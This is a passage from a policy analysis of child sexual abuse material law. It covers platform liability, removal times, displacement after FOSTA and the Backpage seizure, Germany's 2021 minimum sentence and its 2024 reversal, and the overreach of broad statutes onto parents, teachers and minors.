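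No court has tested these claims, and Jankowicz writes as a campaigner and a victim of deepfake sexual abuse. The link between the recordings and Grok's output may be the hardest part to prove. A model could produce a likeness from a photograph a user supplied, without having learned it from recordings of abuse, and xAI holds most of the evidence about its training data. If the case survives an early motion to dismiss, the plaintiff's lawyers can demand that evidence. Neither the TAKE IT DOWN Act nor a report to the FTC would give a survivor that right.

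Removal duties would not protect Doe from further images, because deleting old copies does not stop a generator from producing more. In her complaint, Doe treats each new image as a new injury.

### The STOP CSAM and EARN IT bills

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from most civil claims over content provided by others, but not from federal criminal charges. The protection may be weaker for xAI than for an ordinary host because Grok itself produces the images, but courts have not settled how section 230 applies to generative AI.

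A case against Twitter, now X, shows how section 230 protects platforms. Two boys had been tricked into making sexual videos at 13, and a compilation later appeared on Twitter. According to their complaint, one of them reported it and sent proof of his age, and Twitter answered that it had found no violation. Twitter removed the video nine days after the first report, after a federal agent intervened. By then it had 167,000 views. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled that section 230 barred most of the boys' claims, including the claim that Twitter had knowingly benefited from sex trafficking. The court let them pursue claims that Twitter had been too slow to report the video to NCMEC and had made it too hard for users to report such material.

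The EARN IT Act would remove platforms' section 230 protection from civil claims under federal CSAM law and from civil claims and criminal charges under state CSAM laws. It would also create a commission to write voluntary best practices. The STOP CSAM Act would give victims a new right to sue companies that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly host CSAM or help people exploit children. Recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it.

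Supporters expect this to change what companies spend money on. A company that saves $10 million by employing too few moderators now keeps the savings, while survivors bear most of the harm. If survivors could win $50 million in damages, employing the moderators would be cheaper. Lawsuits also would not depend on a regulator's budget or priorities, and they could make internal documents public, as Doe's lawsuit might.

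Neither bill is known to have become law. Senators introduced EARN IT in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it each time, but the full Senate never voted on it. The committee approved the latest version of STOP CSAM unanimously in June 2025. If that bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

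### Removal times and returning copies

The clearest experiment on removal speed predates the TAKE IT DOWN Act. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nude images of fictional adults on X and reported half as copyright violations and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after more than three weeks.

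Copyright law exposed X to damages if it ignored a notice, whereas its nudity policy was then only its own rule. The experiment was small, covered one platform and used no images of children, but it is unusually good evidence that legal liability speeds up removal. It also supports the critics' concern, since X seems to have deleted everything reported under copyright law.

Platforms treat CSAM more seriously than adult nudity, but removal is still uneven. In 2021 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection analysed about 5.4 million images that its automated system had found on the services of more than 760 companies. The median removal time after a notice was 24 hours, but one image in ten stayed up for around six weeks or longer. Nearly half of the images had prompted an earlier notice to the same company. These figures come mostly from hosts where the system had repeatedly found CSAM, so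 the average company probably performed better.

A 48-hour limit could help survivors whose images stay up for weeks, but only if they know where those images are. It would do little about images that come back, because a company can meet every deadline and still let someone upload the same picture next month. Hash matching at the point of upload addresses repeat uploads directly, so Ofcom's demands on file-sharing services are likely to help survivors more per service than faster responses to requests would.

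No known study compares removal times before and after May 2026. The FTC could make one possible by asking large platforms for the time of each request and removal, and the number of identical or altered copies that later reappeared.

### Whether liability makes firms safer

The evidence from X and the file-sharing services suggests that firms respond to legal pressure when they know what the law requires. The effects of open-ended liability are harder to predict. A company that could be sued over any image it should have noticed can reduce its risk by improving detection, but also by banning nudity, closing its chat features or deleting accounts that look suspicious. After Congress narrowed section 230 for sex trafficking in 2018, some services removed lawful sections rather than police them. Small firms are especially likely to do this, because the cost of defending even a suit they would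 win can ruin them.

Another objection is that liability could discourage companies from looking for abuse. If a plaintiff has to prove that a company knew about an image, the company's detection records are the best evidence against it. Suppose a company's classifier flags 100,000 files and its moderators take a week to review them. A lawyer could argue that the company knew about every unlawful file from the first day. A rival that never scanned would have no such records. A New York judge created a similar problem in 1995 by holding that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for users' posts partly because it moderated them. Congress passed section 230 largely to reverse that result.

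A recklessness standard, as in STOP CSAM, reduces this problem because a jury might consider a company reckless for not looking. But it brings back the Fourth Amendment problem with compulsory searches, since a defendant could argue that the threat of lawsuits forced the company to scan.

A narrower rule could keep much of the benefit. Congress could let survivors sue a company that ignored a specific notice or repeatedly allowed an image it had removed to be posted again. It could also protect companies that search voluntarily and act promptly on what they find. The boys in the Twitter case would probably have had a claim under this rule. The rule would not make a company liable for missing one new image despite careful scanning.

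## Displacement to other services, tools and countries

When a law makes an offence harder to commit in one place, some people stop and others carry on somewhere else. Criminologists call the move displacement. With CSAM it can take four forms:

- Offenders use a different service, such as a forum with no moderators.
- They switch technology, for example from a company's image generator to a model on their own computer.
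- They, or the sites they use, move to another country.
- They commit a different type of offence, such as collecting recordings of real abuse because a ban has made synthetic images harder to get.

A ban on synthetic images could do more harm than good if it sent people back to recordings of real children, though there is no evidence that this has happened. Displacement is rarely complete, because people have to find a new site, learn how it works and decide whether to trust it, and some give up.

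### Telling a fall from a move

The displacement rate is the rise in offending elsewhere divided by the fall at the place the law targeted. Suppose a law cuts abusive posts on one platform by 1,000 a week but causes 600 more on other services. The displacement rate is 60%, and the net fall is 400 posts a week. A researcher who counted only the first platform would report a fall of 1,000, while one who counted only the other services might conclude that the law had made things worse.

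The rise in offending elsewhere is hard to measure because some of it would have happened anyway and some offenders move to places researchers cannot see. A study of displacement therefore has to count activity at several likely destinations, in addition to the baseline and repeated surveys that any sound evaluation needs. It could also sample devices that police seize, which may hold traces of offending wherever it took place.

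Researchers need to keep counting for years after a law takes effect, because a ban that looks successful after one year may not have a lasting effect. *The illegal market for sex in the United States* (Shah, 2026) reviews the effects of several bans on prostitution. When a district in Indonesia criminalised sex work, the market shrank at once, but within five years it had returned to its original size and more of it was underground. A ban on buying sex in Northern Ireland reduced sales at first, but three years later there was little sign of lower demand.

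### FOSTA and the seizure of Backpage

The closest well-studied parallel is an American law against online sex trafficking, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) of 2018. It removed part of the legal protection that section 230 gives platforms and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution. The penalties are higher if the operator recklessly contributes to sex trafficking.

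Congress passed FOSTA on 21 March 2018. Two days later Craigslist, a classified advertising site, closed its personals section. On 6 April the Justice Department seized Backpage, the largest site for advertising commercial sex, where some of the advertisements sold children. Prosecutors did this without FOSTA, which became law on 11 April.

*Sex Trafficking* (2021), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the law from those of the seizure. Together they led many operators to move their sites overseas, mainly to Europe, while buyers and sellers scattered across many smaller sites. The trade had also moved in 2010, when Craigslist closed its adult section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general and the ads went to Backpage.

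The move made investigations harder. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, and investigators knew how it worked. According to a 2019 FBI document that GAO cites, the bureau's ability to identify and find trafficking victims and perpetrators fell significantly after the site closed. Requests to foreign countries for evidence can take months or years.

Prosecutors also made little use of the new offence. By March 2021 they had brought one case under its aggravated provisions, and no victim had won damages or restitution through it. Justice Department officials said that the law was new and that older charges, such as racketeering and money laundering, had worked well. That explanation weakens the case that prosecutors needed a new offence.

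*Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) compared 153 American cities, some of which had relied on the two sites much more than others. Advertising on other sites increased most in the cities that had used the two sites most, which suggests that the closures caused the increase. Over the months studied, about 40 advertisements appeared on other sites for every 100 that the closures removed. By the seventh month the figure was 73. About three-quarters of the increase went to sites outside American jurisdiction.

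The same comparison found no statistically significant effect on trafficking cases, prostitution arrests, rapes or killings of women. The trafficking result is only weak evidence of no effect. The best estimate was a fall of 2.5%, but the margin of error ranged from a fall of about a third to a rise of more than a quarter. The trafficking data also miss many victims, because they came from reports by charities, police and the news media.

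A later draft by some of the same researchers, *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues), is more favourable to the law. It uses prices from a site where buyers review sex workers. After FOSTA, prices for the youngest group rose by 7% to 17% relative to those for older people, which would make sense if minors had become harder to sell. The researchers also found that at least two surviving advertising sites had tightened their written rules on minors. But the review site lists nobody as under 18, so the researchers had to infer which people might be children, and sellers may have charged more because the risk had grown. The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that selling minors can become harder even when the market moves overseas.

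The closure of Backpage also harmed some adults who sold sex by choice. In a survey of 98 sex workers that Shah cites, 73% said they had become less economically stable after the site closed, and 33.8% reported more violence from clients. Many had used online advertising to check clients before meeting them. The researchers recruited people through social media and activist networks, so the percentages may not apply to sex workers in general. Reason (2024), a libertarian magazine, describes a larger national survey of 440 sex workers that also found harm from the loss of online platforms. These surveys do not necessarily conflict with the finding on rapes and killings, because that finding covers everyone in a city, and a change in violence against a small group could easily be too small to detect.

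### What carries over to CSAM

Some of this experience probably applies to CSAM. Offenders can change websites easily, and a large company that answers police requests is more useful to investigators than a small foreign site that ignores them. A law that made mainstream platforms unusable for offenders could therefore leave police with fewer leads, even if it also reduced offending.

The sex trade differs from CSAM sharing in other ways. People who advertise sex can't hide completely, because strangers in a particular city have to be able to find them easily. People who share files have no such need, so they may move more readily. On the other hand, the advertising sites could move to countries where prostitution is legal, whereas recordings of child abuse are illegal in most of the world. The harm to displaced sex workers is a reason for care with broad rules that also affect adults, but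 not for tolerating sites that share CSAM, since nobody has a legitimate livelihood in it.

Research on other illegal markets suggests that enforcement is more likely to reduce illegal activity, rather than just move it, when it targets many sellers or sites. According to studies that Zeng and colleagues review, closing one or two large online drug markets mostly moved customers to the remaining ones, but action against many individual drug sellers cut illegal sales without a matching rise elsewhere. Blocking many piracy sites at once also led some people to pay for films and music. This is probably because substitutes are harder to find when most of the obvious ones have gone too.

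Even then, the people who give up may be the least dangerous. Shah describes a British study that found the remaining clients were riskier after laws against soliciting sex in public. If warnings and bans mainly put off curious or casual viewers of CSAM, a 30% fall in the number of viewers might prevent much less than 30% of the harm.

### The countries that host the material

The most data is available on displacement of hosting, because hotlines record where the server behind each illegal web page is. The IWF's *URL analysis* describes sites that move to another country to avoid removal, and the IWF says it keeps tracking them after they move.

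The pattern changed a great deal between 2024 and 2025. The table combines figures from IWF's *Geographic Insights* with figures from the hotline association INHOPE. INHOPE's 2024 shares come from *A record number of two and a half million URLs*, published by NMHH, Hungary's media authority. For 2025, INHOPE's *Annual Report* and its *Webinar recap launch of the 2025 annual report* give different figures, possibly because one covers suspected material and the other confirmed material.

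| Share of pages hosted in | IWF, 2024 | IWF, 2025 | INHOPE, 2024 | INHOPE, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 29% | 11% | 59% | 36% or 43% |
| Bulgaria | 9% | 28% | 4% | 5% |
| United States | 14% | 16% | 13% | 11% or 9% |
| Romania | 7% | 7% | Not listed | 14% or 11% |

The fall in Dutch hosting is probably real, because a third source also shows it. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Ireland's hotline counted 11,779 cases hosted in the Netherlands in 2024 and 1,289 in 2025, and that the hotline attributed the fall to "concerted enforcement activity".

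It is less clear where the material went, because the sources disagree. IWF's *Children and victims of child sexual abuse are being failed* reports about 49,000 fewer pages in the Netherlands and about 63,000 more in Bulgaria, which looks like a move from one country to the other. INHOPE's figures, however, show hardly any change in Bulgaria's share, and the Irish hotline found 59% of its cases in Vietnam. In Germany, IWF's count quadrupled to 18,401 while the Irish hotline's fell to 13.

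These contradictions arise partly because the hotlines search different places. A single site with thousands of pages can also change a country's ranking when it moves. Lithuania had 534 pages in IWF's figures for 2023, 8,484 in 2024 and 1,985 in 2025, and offenders in Lithuania are unlikely to have changed their behaviour that much. The country of the server is weak evidence of where the offenders or the children are.

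Reporting effort also distorts the totals. In a policy statement, INHOPE (2026) left Bulgaria out of its country shares because Bulgaria's reporting activity made up 72% of the original total. INHOPE also warned that countries hosting 55% of the remaining pages were about to lose their hotline funding. If those hotlines closed, the number of reports would fall because fewer people would be looking.

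The European Union's overall share of hosting changed little, despite large shifts between its members. They hosted 62% of the pages that IWF acted on in 2024 and 63% in 2025. The number of separate domains also rose by 20%, to 7,268, though IWF's *Domain Analysis* cautions that its data cannot show whether the worldwide number rose. Dutch enforcement may still have helped, because moving a site takes its operators time and money, and every country that acts leaves them fewer places to go. But the Dutch figures alone would greatly exaggerate what the enforcement achieved.

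Images can also stay online for longer when they move to a country without a hotline. INHOPE reports a response time of 1.4 days within its network of hotlines and up to 41 days outside it. The comparison is imperfect because the second figure describes the slowest cases.

Countries without laws on AI-generated child sexual abuse material could attract people who sell it. In 2025, police from 19 countries worked together against a platform that sold such images and identified nearly 300 users. GI-TOC, which researches organised crime, reports that Europol found the operation "exceptionally challenging" because national laws were missing. The operation shows that police can cooperate despite these gaps, but it does not show that offenders chose countries because of them.

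### Nudification services and model add-ons

The best evidence on displacement of fake sexual images concerns images of adults. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and a week later one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes closed because a company had stopped providing it with an essential service. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined activity on three other sites over the following five months.

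The study predicted how many posts each site's deepfake section would have had without these events, using a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic sections that had followed a similar trend beforehand. The actual numbers were higher. One site had 737 more posts a week than predicted and 111 more newly active contributors. On another, a section for AI-generated images gained 103 posts a week, though two related sections showed no significant change. A board where people ask for sexual images gained almost 3,300 posts a week, and 86% of its sampled discussions began with a request for a fake.

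So the activity did not collapse, but it is harder to tell whether users of the closed site moved, because the researchers did not track individuals across sites. The increase on one of the three had also begun in March, weeks before the vote. Image generators were improving throughout the period, which would have increased the number of deepfakes but not of ordinary pornography, so the prediction was probably too low. The study also ended before platforms had to comply with the 48-hour removal rule, so it measured the effect of announcing the law more than the effect of enforcing it.

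In 2016, campaigners in South Korea helped to close a site that had run for 17 years and had more than a million users. *My body is not your Porn* (2026) recounts how the wider trade in images taken without consent, on which file-sharing companies had built a business, survived the closure. But the campaign also led to a law that made online services directly responsible for moderating such images, which may matter more than closing one site.

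Nudification services might be easier to disrupt because many depend on the same few companies. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an audit of 85 of these sites, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and Google handled sign-in for 53. If those companies refused to serve them, dozens of sites would have to find new suppliers at the same time. This would be closer to the broad enforcement that reduced piracy than to the seizure of a single website.

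Payment companies have similar power, and in 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked them to stop serving sellers of deepfake tools. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that one large site for sharing AI models turned to cryptocurrency after its payment processor withdrew, so a business can survive without card payments. It may still lose customers, because a schoolboy who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate is more likely to have a bank card than a cryptocurrency account. There seem to be no published figures on how many customers such services lose after a payment ban, a lawsuit or a national block, or on how many of the services reopen under another name.

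Even less is known about what happens to add-ons for image models. Deleting one from a public hosting site does not remove the copies people have already downloaded, and the IWF warns that such small files are easy to share privately. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) finds that the communities it studied, which make sexual deepfakes, already use file-sharing services as well as model-hosting sites and are moving further underground.

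Public hosting sites record how often people download each file. Mai and colleagues point out that this information disappears when the files move to private forums or messaging channels. After a removal, researchers may not be able to tell whether 10% or 90% of the users found another source. Removal is still worthwhile because newcomers can no longer come across the file on a popular website, but it probably has little effect on people who already belong to a private group.

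### Services that leave a country

A company can also respond to a law by blocking users in the country that passed it. Of the file-sharing services that Ofcom targeted, more became unavailable in Britain than moved to adopt hash matching.

Hash matching can stop a survivor's pictures from being uploaded again, wherever the uploader lives. If a service only blocks British visitors, people in every other country can still see the pictures, and the service does not have to become safer. Blocking does remove an easy source of CSAM for British users, but it also cuts lawful customers off from their files. Ofcom's count of services that have left Britain is therefore a better measure of the fall in British users' exposure than of how much abuse material has been removed.

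FOSTA produced a similar withdrawal. The leading American review site for commercial sex blocked visitors from the United States in April 2018 and restored their access in December 2019. Zeng, Chen and colleagues found that searches for its main substitute increased during the block. Because a service can return, a regulator that closes a case when the service withdraws may have to reopen it.

### Does scanning push offenders to encrypted services?

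Critics of scanning argue that it will catch only careless people because the rest will move to end-to-end encrypted services, which EU negotiators have provisionally left out of the CSA Regulation. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. According to GAO, FBI documents from 2018 to 2020 describe growing use of social media and messaging platforms, some of them encrypted, in sex trafficking. But those platforms were becoming more popular generally, and the closure of Backpage had given traffickers another reason to use them.

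Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU in December 2020, and reports fell. This fall cannot show whether offending rose, fell or stayed the same, because the scans had produced the reports. If scanning had driven offenders away, some should have returned when it stopped, but the reports would not have captured their return.

Supporters of scanning reply that many offenders keep using ordinary platforms, and they are clearly right. Companies have scanned openly for years, and the CyberTipline still receives millions of reports a year. Even allowing for duplicates and mistakes, a great many people did not move to other services or did not know they should. But the reports cannot show how many others left, because someone who moves to an encrypted service stops appearing in them. Estimating that share would require another source, such as police records, collected in the same way for several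 years, of which services people used before their arrest.

How easily offenders can move to another service may also depend on the offence. Adults who exchange files can agree to use any service, but someone who wants to groom a child has to go where children are. He can still make contact on a public platform and then continue in private. FBI officials told GAO that buyers and sellers of sex often do this. Safety measures at the point of first contact could therefore protect children even if the later messages are encrypted. A simple way for children to report a conversation could also protect them, because a child can read the messages even when the company cannot.

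## People and material caught by broad wording

Most CSAM offences depend on what a picture shows and who has it, regardless of motive. Otherwise prosecutors would have to prove a sexual motive in every case, and a careful offender could deny one. But the same offence can also cover a mother who forwards a picture to warn other parents, or a teenager who sends one to a partner. This problem is unusually well documented in Germany, because parliament made the law much harsher in 2021 and partly reversed the change in 2024.

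### Germany's one-year minimum sentence

On 1 July 2021, Germany raised the minimum sentence to one year in prison for distributing or possessing CSAM that showed a child under 14. This made both offences a *Verbrechen*, roughly a felony, which in German law is any offence with a minimum of a year or more. For lesser offences, prosecutors can drop minor cases, sometimes in return for a payment, or settle them with a written penalty order instead of a trial. The reform removed both options, which were the usual ways of avoiding a sentence.

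| | Before July 2021 | July 2021 to June 2024 | Since 28 June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | 3 months to 5 years | 1 to 10 years | 6 months to 10 years |
| Possession | A fine, or up to 3 years | 1 to 5 years | 3 months to 5 years |
| Can prosecutors drop minor cases? | Yes | No | Yes |

The Bundesregierung's bill *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung der Mindeststrafen des § 184b* (2024) described the cases that forced the reversal. Especially often, they involved parents and teachers who had found CSAM on a teenager's phone and forwarded it to alert other parents, colleagues or the head teacher. Other people had sent an acquaintance a screenshot to warn them that a hacker had replaced their profile picture with CSAM. A young woman in Buchen faced a possession charge because her phone had saved a file automatically and she had neglected to delete it. The bill gives no count of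 such cases.

A Munich judge who had handled about 75 CSAM cases a year since 2005 thought the new minimum sentence for sharing CSAM was unconstitutional. The defendant in his case was angry about something an eight-year-old had done and had shared a picture to expose the child to other parents. He wrote that the defendant certainly had no sexual interest in children (AG München, *Vorlagebeschluss wegen Bedenken hinsichtlich der Verfassungsmäßigkeit des geänderten Strafrahmens des § 184b*, 2022). Humiliating the child was punishable by a fine or at most two years in prison, but sharing the picture now meant at least one year.

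The judge also pointed out that civil servants automatically lose their posts if a court sentences them to a year or more. Many German teachers are civil servants, so a teacher who forwarded a picture to the wrong person could lose their career. The judge feared that the minimum sentence might even encourage offending, because someone who already faces a year in prison for a few pictures has less to lose by downloading more.

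The Constitutional Court dismissed his referral, and a similar one from Wuppertal, without deciding whether the law was constitutional, according to *Das Gesetz zur Anpassung der Mindeststrafen bei den Besitzdelikten § 184b StGB* (Schmidt, 2024). That left parliament to fix the problem. The German judges' association had warned about it in 2020, before the law passed, and the state justice ministers asked for a change in 2022. Parliament lowered the minimum sentences in May 2024 but kept the higher maximums.

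The government had considered keeping the one-year minimum and adding a lower range for "less serious cases". It rejected this because the offence would have remained a felony, so prosecutors still could not have dropped a case against a worried parent.

### What the police figures show

Police recorded 45,191 cases involving CSAM of children under 14 in 2023, up 7.4%, according to the BKA's *Sexualdelikte zum Nachteil von Kindern und Jugendlichen*. The conservative CDU/CSU group, which opposed the reversal, began its counter-motion with this number (*Entschließungsantrag der Fraktion der CDU/CSU*, 2024). But the rise happened while the one-year minimum was in force, so it is a poor argument for keeping the minimum. Cases then fell to 42,854 in 2024 and 41,677 in 2025, according to the federal abuse commissioner's *PKS Jahresvergleich 2025* (UBSKM, 2026).

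These figures make it unlikely that the reversal caused a large increase in offending. They do not show that lower minimums reduce offending, because the number of cases depends heavily on how many reports arrive from the United States. The government planned no evaluation, saying that the new law only lowered minimum sentences, so there may never be an official count of the parents and teachers it spared.

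### Minors as suspects

Many of the people caught by these laws are children themselves. In 2025, German police identified 34,819 suspects in cases involving CSAM of under-14s, and 44% of them were minors, according to UBSKM's *Sexualisierte Gewalt gegen Kinder und Jugendliche* (2026).

| Suspects in Germany, 2025 | Under 14 | 14 to 17 | All ages | Share who were minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM of children under 14 | 7,481 | 7,680 | 34,819 | 44% |
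| CSAM of 14- to 17-year-olds | 667 | 4,617 | 9,967 | 53% |

More than a fifth of the suspects in the first row are under 14, too young for a German court to convict. Many of the minors had filmed themselves, and others had forwarded pictures to people their own age without thinking. The interior ministry adds that many did not know they might be committing a crime (Bundesministerium des Innern's *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (2025)). The detectives' union BDK reports that minors were suspects in more than half of the cases in one German state, and that most of these minors had taken pictures of themselves, downloaded CSAM or shared it in chat groups.

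A girl whose classmates pass around a picture of her is still a victim, even if none of them has a sexual interest in children. But anyone who reads "34,819 suspects" as a count of adults who prey on children will be badly misled.

Cases involving pictures of 14- to 17-year-olds rose by 20% in 2025, to a record 11,515. Patzig (2026), in *KI treibt Jugendporno-Fallzahlen auf Rekordhöhe*, attributes the record to AI. AI may well have contributed, but the published totals do not separate AI-generated images from photographs, and cases had already more than tripled between 2020 and 2024.

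Juvenile courts in Germany do not apply adult minimum sentences, so the 2021 law did not expose 15-year-olds to an automatic year in prison, but it removed the simplest way to drop a juvenile case. The German government called the reversal urgent partly for this reason, since teenagers usually act out of naivety, curiosity or a wish to impress.

### Pupils who make fake nudes of classmates

Putting a classmate's photograph through a nudification tool is more deliberate than forwarding a picture in a chat group, and authorities have responded to pupils who do it in very different ways. In December 2023, police in the Miami area arrested two boys aged 13 and 14 on felony charges for allegedly making fake nudes of classmates. A few months later, a school district in Beverly Hills expelled five pupils over similar pictures. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, where more than 20 girls had reported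 fakes, a juvenile court in 2024 gave 15 minors a year's probation and ordered them to attend classes on equality and the responsible use of technology.

Prosecution has some advantages for the victim. Police can seize phones and find out who has copies, which a school usually cannot do, and a court can order the boy to stay away from her. Schools may also handle these cases badly. In Louisiana in 2025, a school expelled a 13-year-old girl for attacking a boy she accused of sharing a fake nude of her. Police later charged two boys over the pictures.

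A CSAM conviction can affect a 14-year-old's education and employment for years, and victims may hesitate to report a classmate if they think he will go to prison. The Spanish court's approach seems the most sensible because it treated the pictures as a crime without treating the boys as adult sex offenders. No known study compares how often pupils repeat the behaviour after prosecution, expulsion or compulsory classes.

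*Mach dein Handy nicht zur Waffe* (Bayerische Justiz, 2026), a prevention guide for teachers and parents from the Bavarian justice authorities, uses example cases to explain which pictures and messages can lead to prosecution or to penalties at school.

German law has been too broad and too narrow at the same time. It exposed teachers to a year in prison, yet Schmidt found that it had a gap concerning people who make realistic deepfakes of real minors.

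### Parents with medical photographs

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and a doctor used them to diagnose an infection and prescribe antibiotics. The father's phone had copied the pictures to his Google account, where Google's software flagged them. The company reported him and closed the account, and he lost his email, contacts, family photographs and phone number.

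The New York Times described the case in August 2022, along with a nearly identical one in Houston. Police investigated both fathers and cleared them. The San Francisco detective had obtained a warrant for everything in the father's account, including his searches and location history. He could not reach the father to say the case was closed, because Google had shut off the father's phone and email. Google still refused to restore either man's account.

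These cases resulted from a classifier that looks for new images, a reviewer who saw the pictures without the medical history, and a reporting law that punishes companies for knowingly failing to report but not for honest mistakes. Even a low error rate produces many false flags when a company scans billions of files. A broad criminal statute was not the cause, because a photograph taken for a doctor is not CSAM under American law, and the police recognised that quickly.

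Nobody has published a reliable count of such parents. Google closed more than 270,000 accounts over CSAM in 2021, but most of those users may have been guilty. A count based on successful appeals would be too low, since Google rejected the appeals of two men the police had cleared.

Some protections for suspended users have improved since. In October 2022 Google said it would give them more detailed reasons and let them submit documents from doctors or the police. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires hosting companies to explain why they have closed an account. It also guarantees an internal appeal, but only on platforms that spread content to the public, which probably excludes private photo backups.

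Mistakes have continued. In 2023 an Australian woman lost her Google account after her seven-year-old son used it to upload a video of his bare bottom to YouTube. Google restored the account only after The New York Times asked about it.

Children also lose privacy when companies report lawful pictures. Donata Vogtschmidt, a left-wing member of the German parliament, told Meister that the many reports that turn out not to involve a crime intrude on the intimate lives of minors, the people whom reporting should protect. A moderator, an NCMEC analyst and a German police officer may all see a teenager's lawful picture of herself before somebody decides that no crime took place.

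### Drawings, novels and adults who look young

Laws on drawings protect no identifiable child, so the case for them depends on the disputed claim that such pictures encourage abuse. Britain's prohibited-images offence dates from 2009. Texas created a comparable offence in 2025, mainly in response to AI, but its wording also covers cartoons and animation.

| | England and Wales, 2009 | Texas, 2025 |
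|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Possession | Possession, viewing or promotion |
| Material | Images that do not look like photographs | Any obscene picture, including cartoons and AI images |
| Who counts as a child | Anyone who gives the predominant impression of being under 18 | Anyone who "appears to be" under 18 |
| Protection for serious works | Films with an official age rating, unless someone has extracted a scene for sexual arousal | Any work with serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value |
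| Who approves a prosecution | The Director of Public Prosecutions | The local prosecutor |
| Maximum for a first offence | 3 years | 2 years |

Manga and anime readers worried about both laws, because artists in those styles often draw adults with large eyes and small bodies. Neither law covers ordinary comics, because the English offence is limited to pornographic images and the Texas offence to obscene ones. Explicit comics do carry a legal risk. In 2014 a court in Middlesbrough gave a man a nine-month suspended sentence for possessing manga-style images of children. A caption stating that a character is 20 would not guarantee that a comic is legal under either law, because both depend on how old the character looks.

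The Texas law protects serious art better on paper, because a jury has to consider the value of the whole work. The English law screens cases better before trial, because one national office has to approve every case. A Texan who keeps such pictures at home may also have a constitutional defence. Gullon-Scott (2026) points out in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that Britain has no equivalent.

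Neither offence covers prose, but some countries' laws do. In 2019, Quebec police arrested the novelist Yvan Godbout, who was accused of producing child pornography because a passage in his horror story described the abuse of a child, although the book plainly condemned it. A judge acquitted him in 2020, more than a year later, and struck down the parts of the Canadian law that had allowed the prosecution.

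Adult performers raise a different problem because their real age can be checked. In 2010, federal prosecutors in Puerto Rico tried a man over a commercially produced film, and a paediatrician testified that the actress was a minor. The actress then flew in with her passport and proved that she had been 19 during filming, and the prosecutors dropped the case. Few defendants could find the performer in time, and AI images have no performer whose age could be checked.

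### Wording that widens or narrows a law

Whether a law refers to someone who "is" a minor or who "appears to be" one matters most for young-looking adults and synthetic images. A law that requires a real minor does not cover wholly synthetic images and is hard to enforce when nobody can identify the child. A law based on appearance covers synthetic images and unidentified children, but also some adults. As a compromise, the EU's 2011 directive lets member states exempt pictures of people who looked like children but were 18 or older. Legislators could achieve much the same by letting a defendant prove the performer's age.

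Most laws require a person to know that they have CSAM, which protects someone whose phone saved a file unnoticed but not someone who noticed it and forgot to delete it. Requiring a sexual motive as well would protect nearly every parent and teacher in the German cases. It would also protect people who sell CSAM purely for money, so motive would work better as a factor in sentencing than as part of the definition. In English law, the photographer's motive does not affect whether a picture is "indecent", so parents who take family photographs rely partly on the common sense of police and juries.

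Exemptions for young people differ widely. German law allows adolescents to make sexual pictures for their own use if everyone shown consents, and a couple may exchange them, according to the media regulator Medienanstalt NRW. The exemption ends when one of them forwards a picture without consent. It does not cover pictures of anyone under 14, so a 14-year-old can become a suspect over a picture from a 13-year-old partner. Texas has a defence for minors in a dating relationship who are no more than two years apart. England has no general exemption, so two 17-year-olds may lawfully have sex but can commit an offence by exchanging nude photographs.

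Defences for reporting and research could solve much of the German problem. US federal law protects someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, provided they show them to nobody else. English law has a broader defence of "legitimate reason". Germany's exemptions cover official and professional duties, so they do not help a parent. They may not protect teachers either. The teachers' association DPhV (2024) warned that teachers who intervene, as their duty of supervision requires, can quickly make themselves liable for possession, and advised them to call the police at once and get the pupil to switch off the phone. AI safety researchers face similar legal uncertainty when they test image generators.

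### Do loopholes or discretion matter more?

Supporters of broad wording argue that every exception gives offenders an excuse, and that prosecutors will not pursue a worried mother. In the German debate, however, the parties that wanted to rely on prosecutors were the ones lowering the minimum sentence. The *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Rechtsausschusses* (2024), the record of the Deutscher Bundestag's legal affairs committee, sets out both positions.

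The CDU/CSU accepted that a parent's warning should not be a felony but wanted parliament to list the exceptions. It objected that the government's bill also downgraded the production and sharing of huge collections of the worst videos, and that lower minimums might reduce sentences in serious cases and weaken investigators' powers. It argued that the list of deserving cases had been stable for some time and that parliament could quickly add to it. The Social Democrats replied that no list would ever be complete and trusted prosecutors to use their discretion well. The liberal FDP agreed that real cases were too varied for a list.

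Events since 2021 support part of each argument. The trouble became acute only when the 2021 law removed prosecutors' discretion, which shows that discretion does filter out minor cases. But parliament can take that discretion away, as it did in 2021 despite the judges' warning. A broad offence that is tolerable with a low minimum sentence can become unjust when a later parliament raises the minimum without changing the definition.

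Prosecutors' discretion also comes late because, as the Greens told the committee, they can drop a case only after somebody has investigated it. According to the AG München, a case usually involves a search of the home, the seizure of every phone and computer for months, and about a year's wait for trial. Convicted defendants typically also pay €3,000 to €6,000 for the expert who examined the devices. A parent whose case ends without charge may still have had their home searched, lost their devices for months and had to explain both to an employer.

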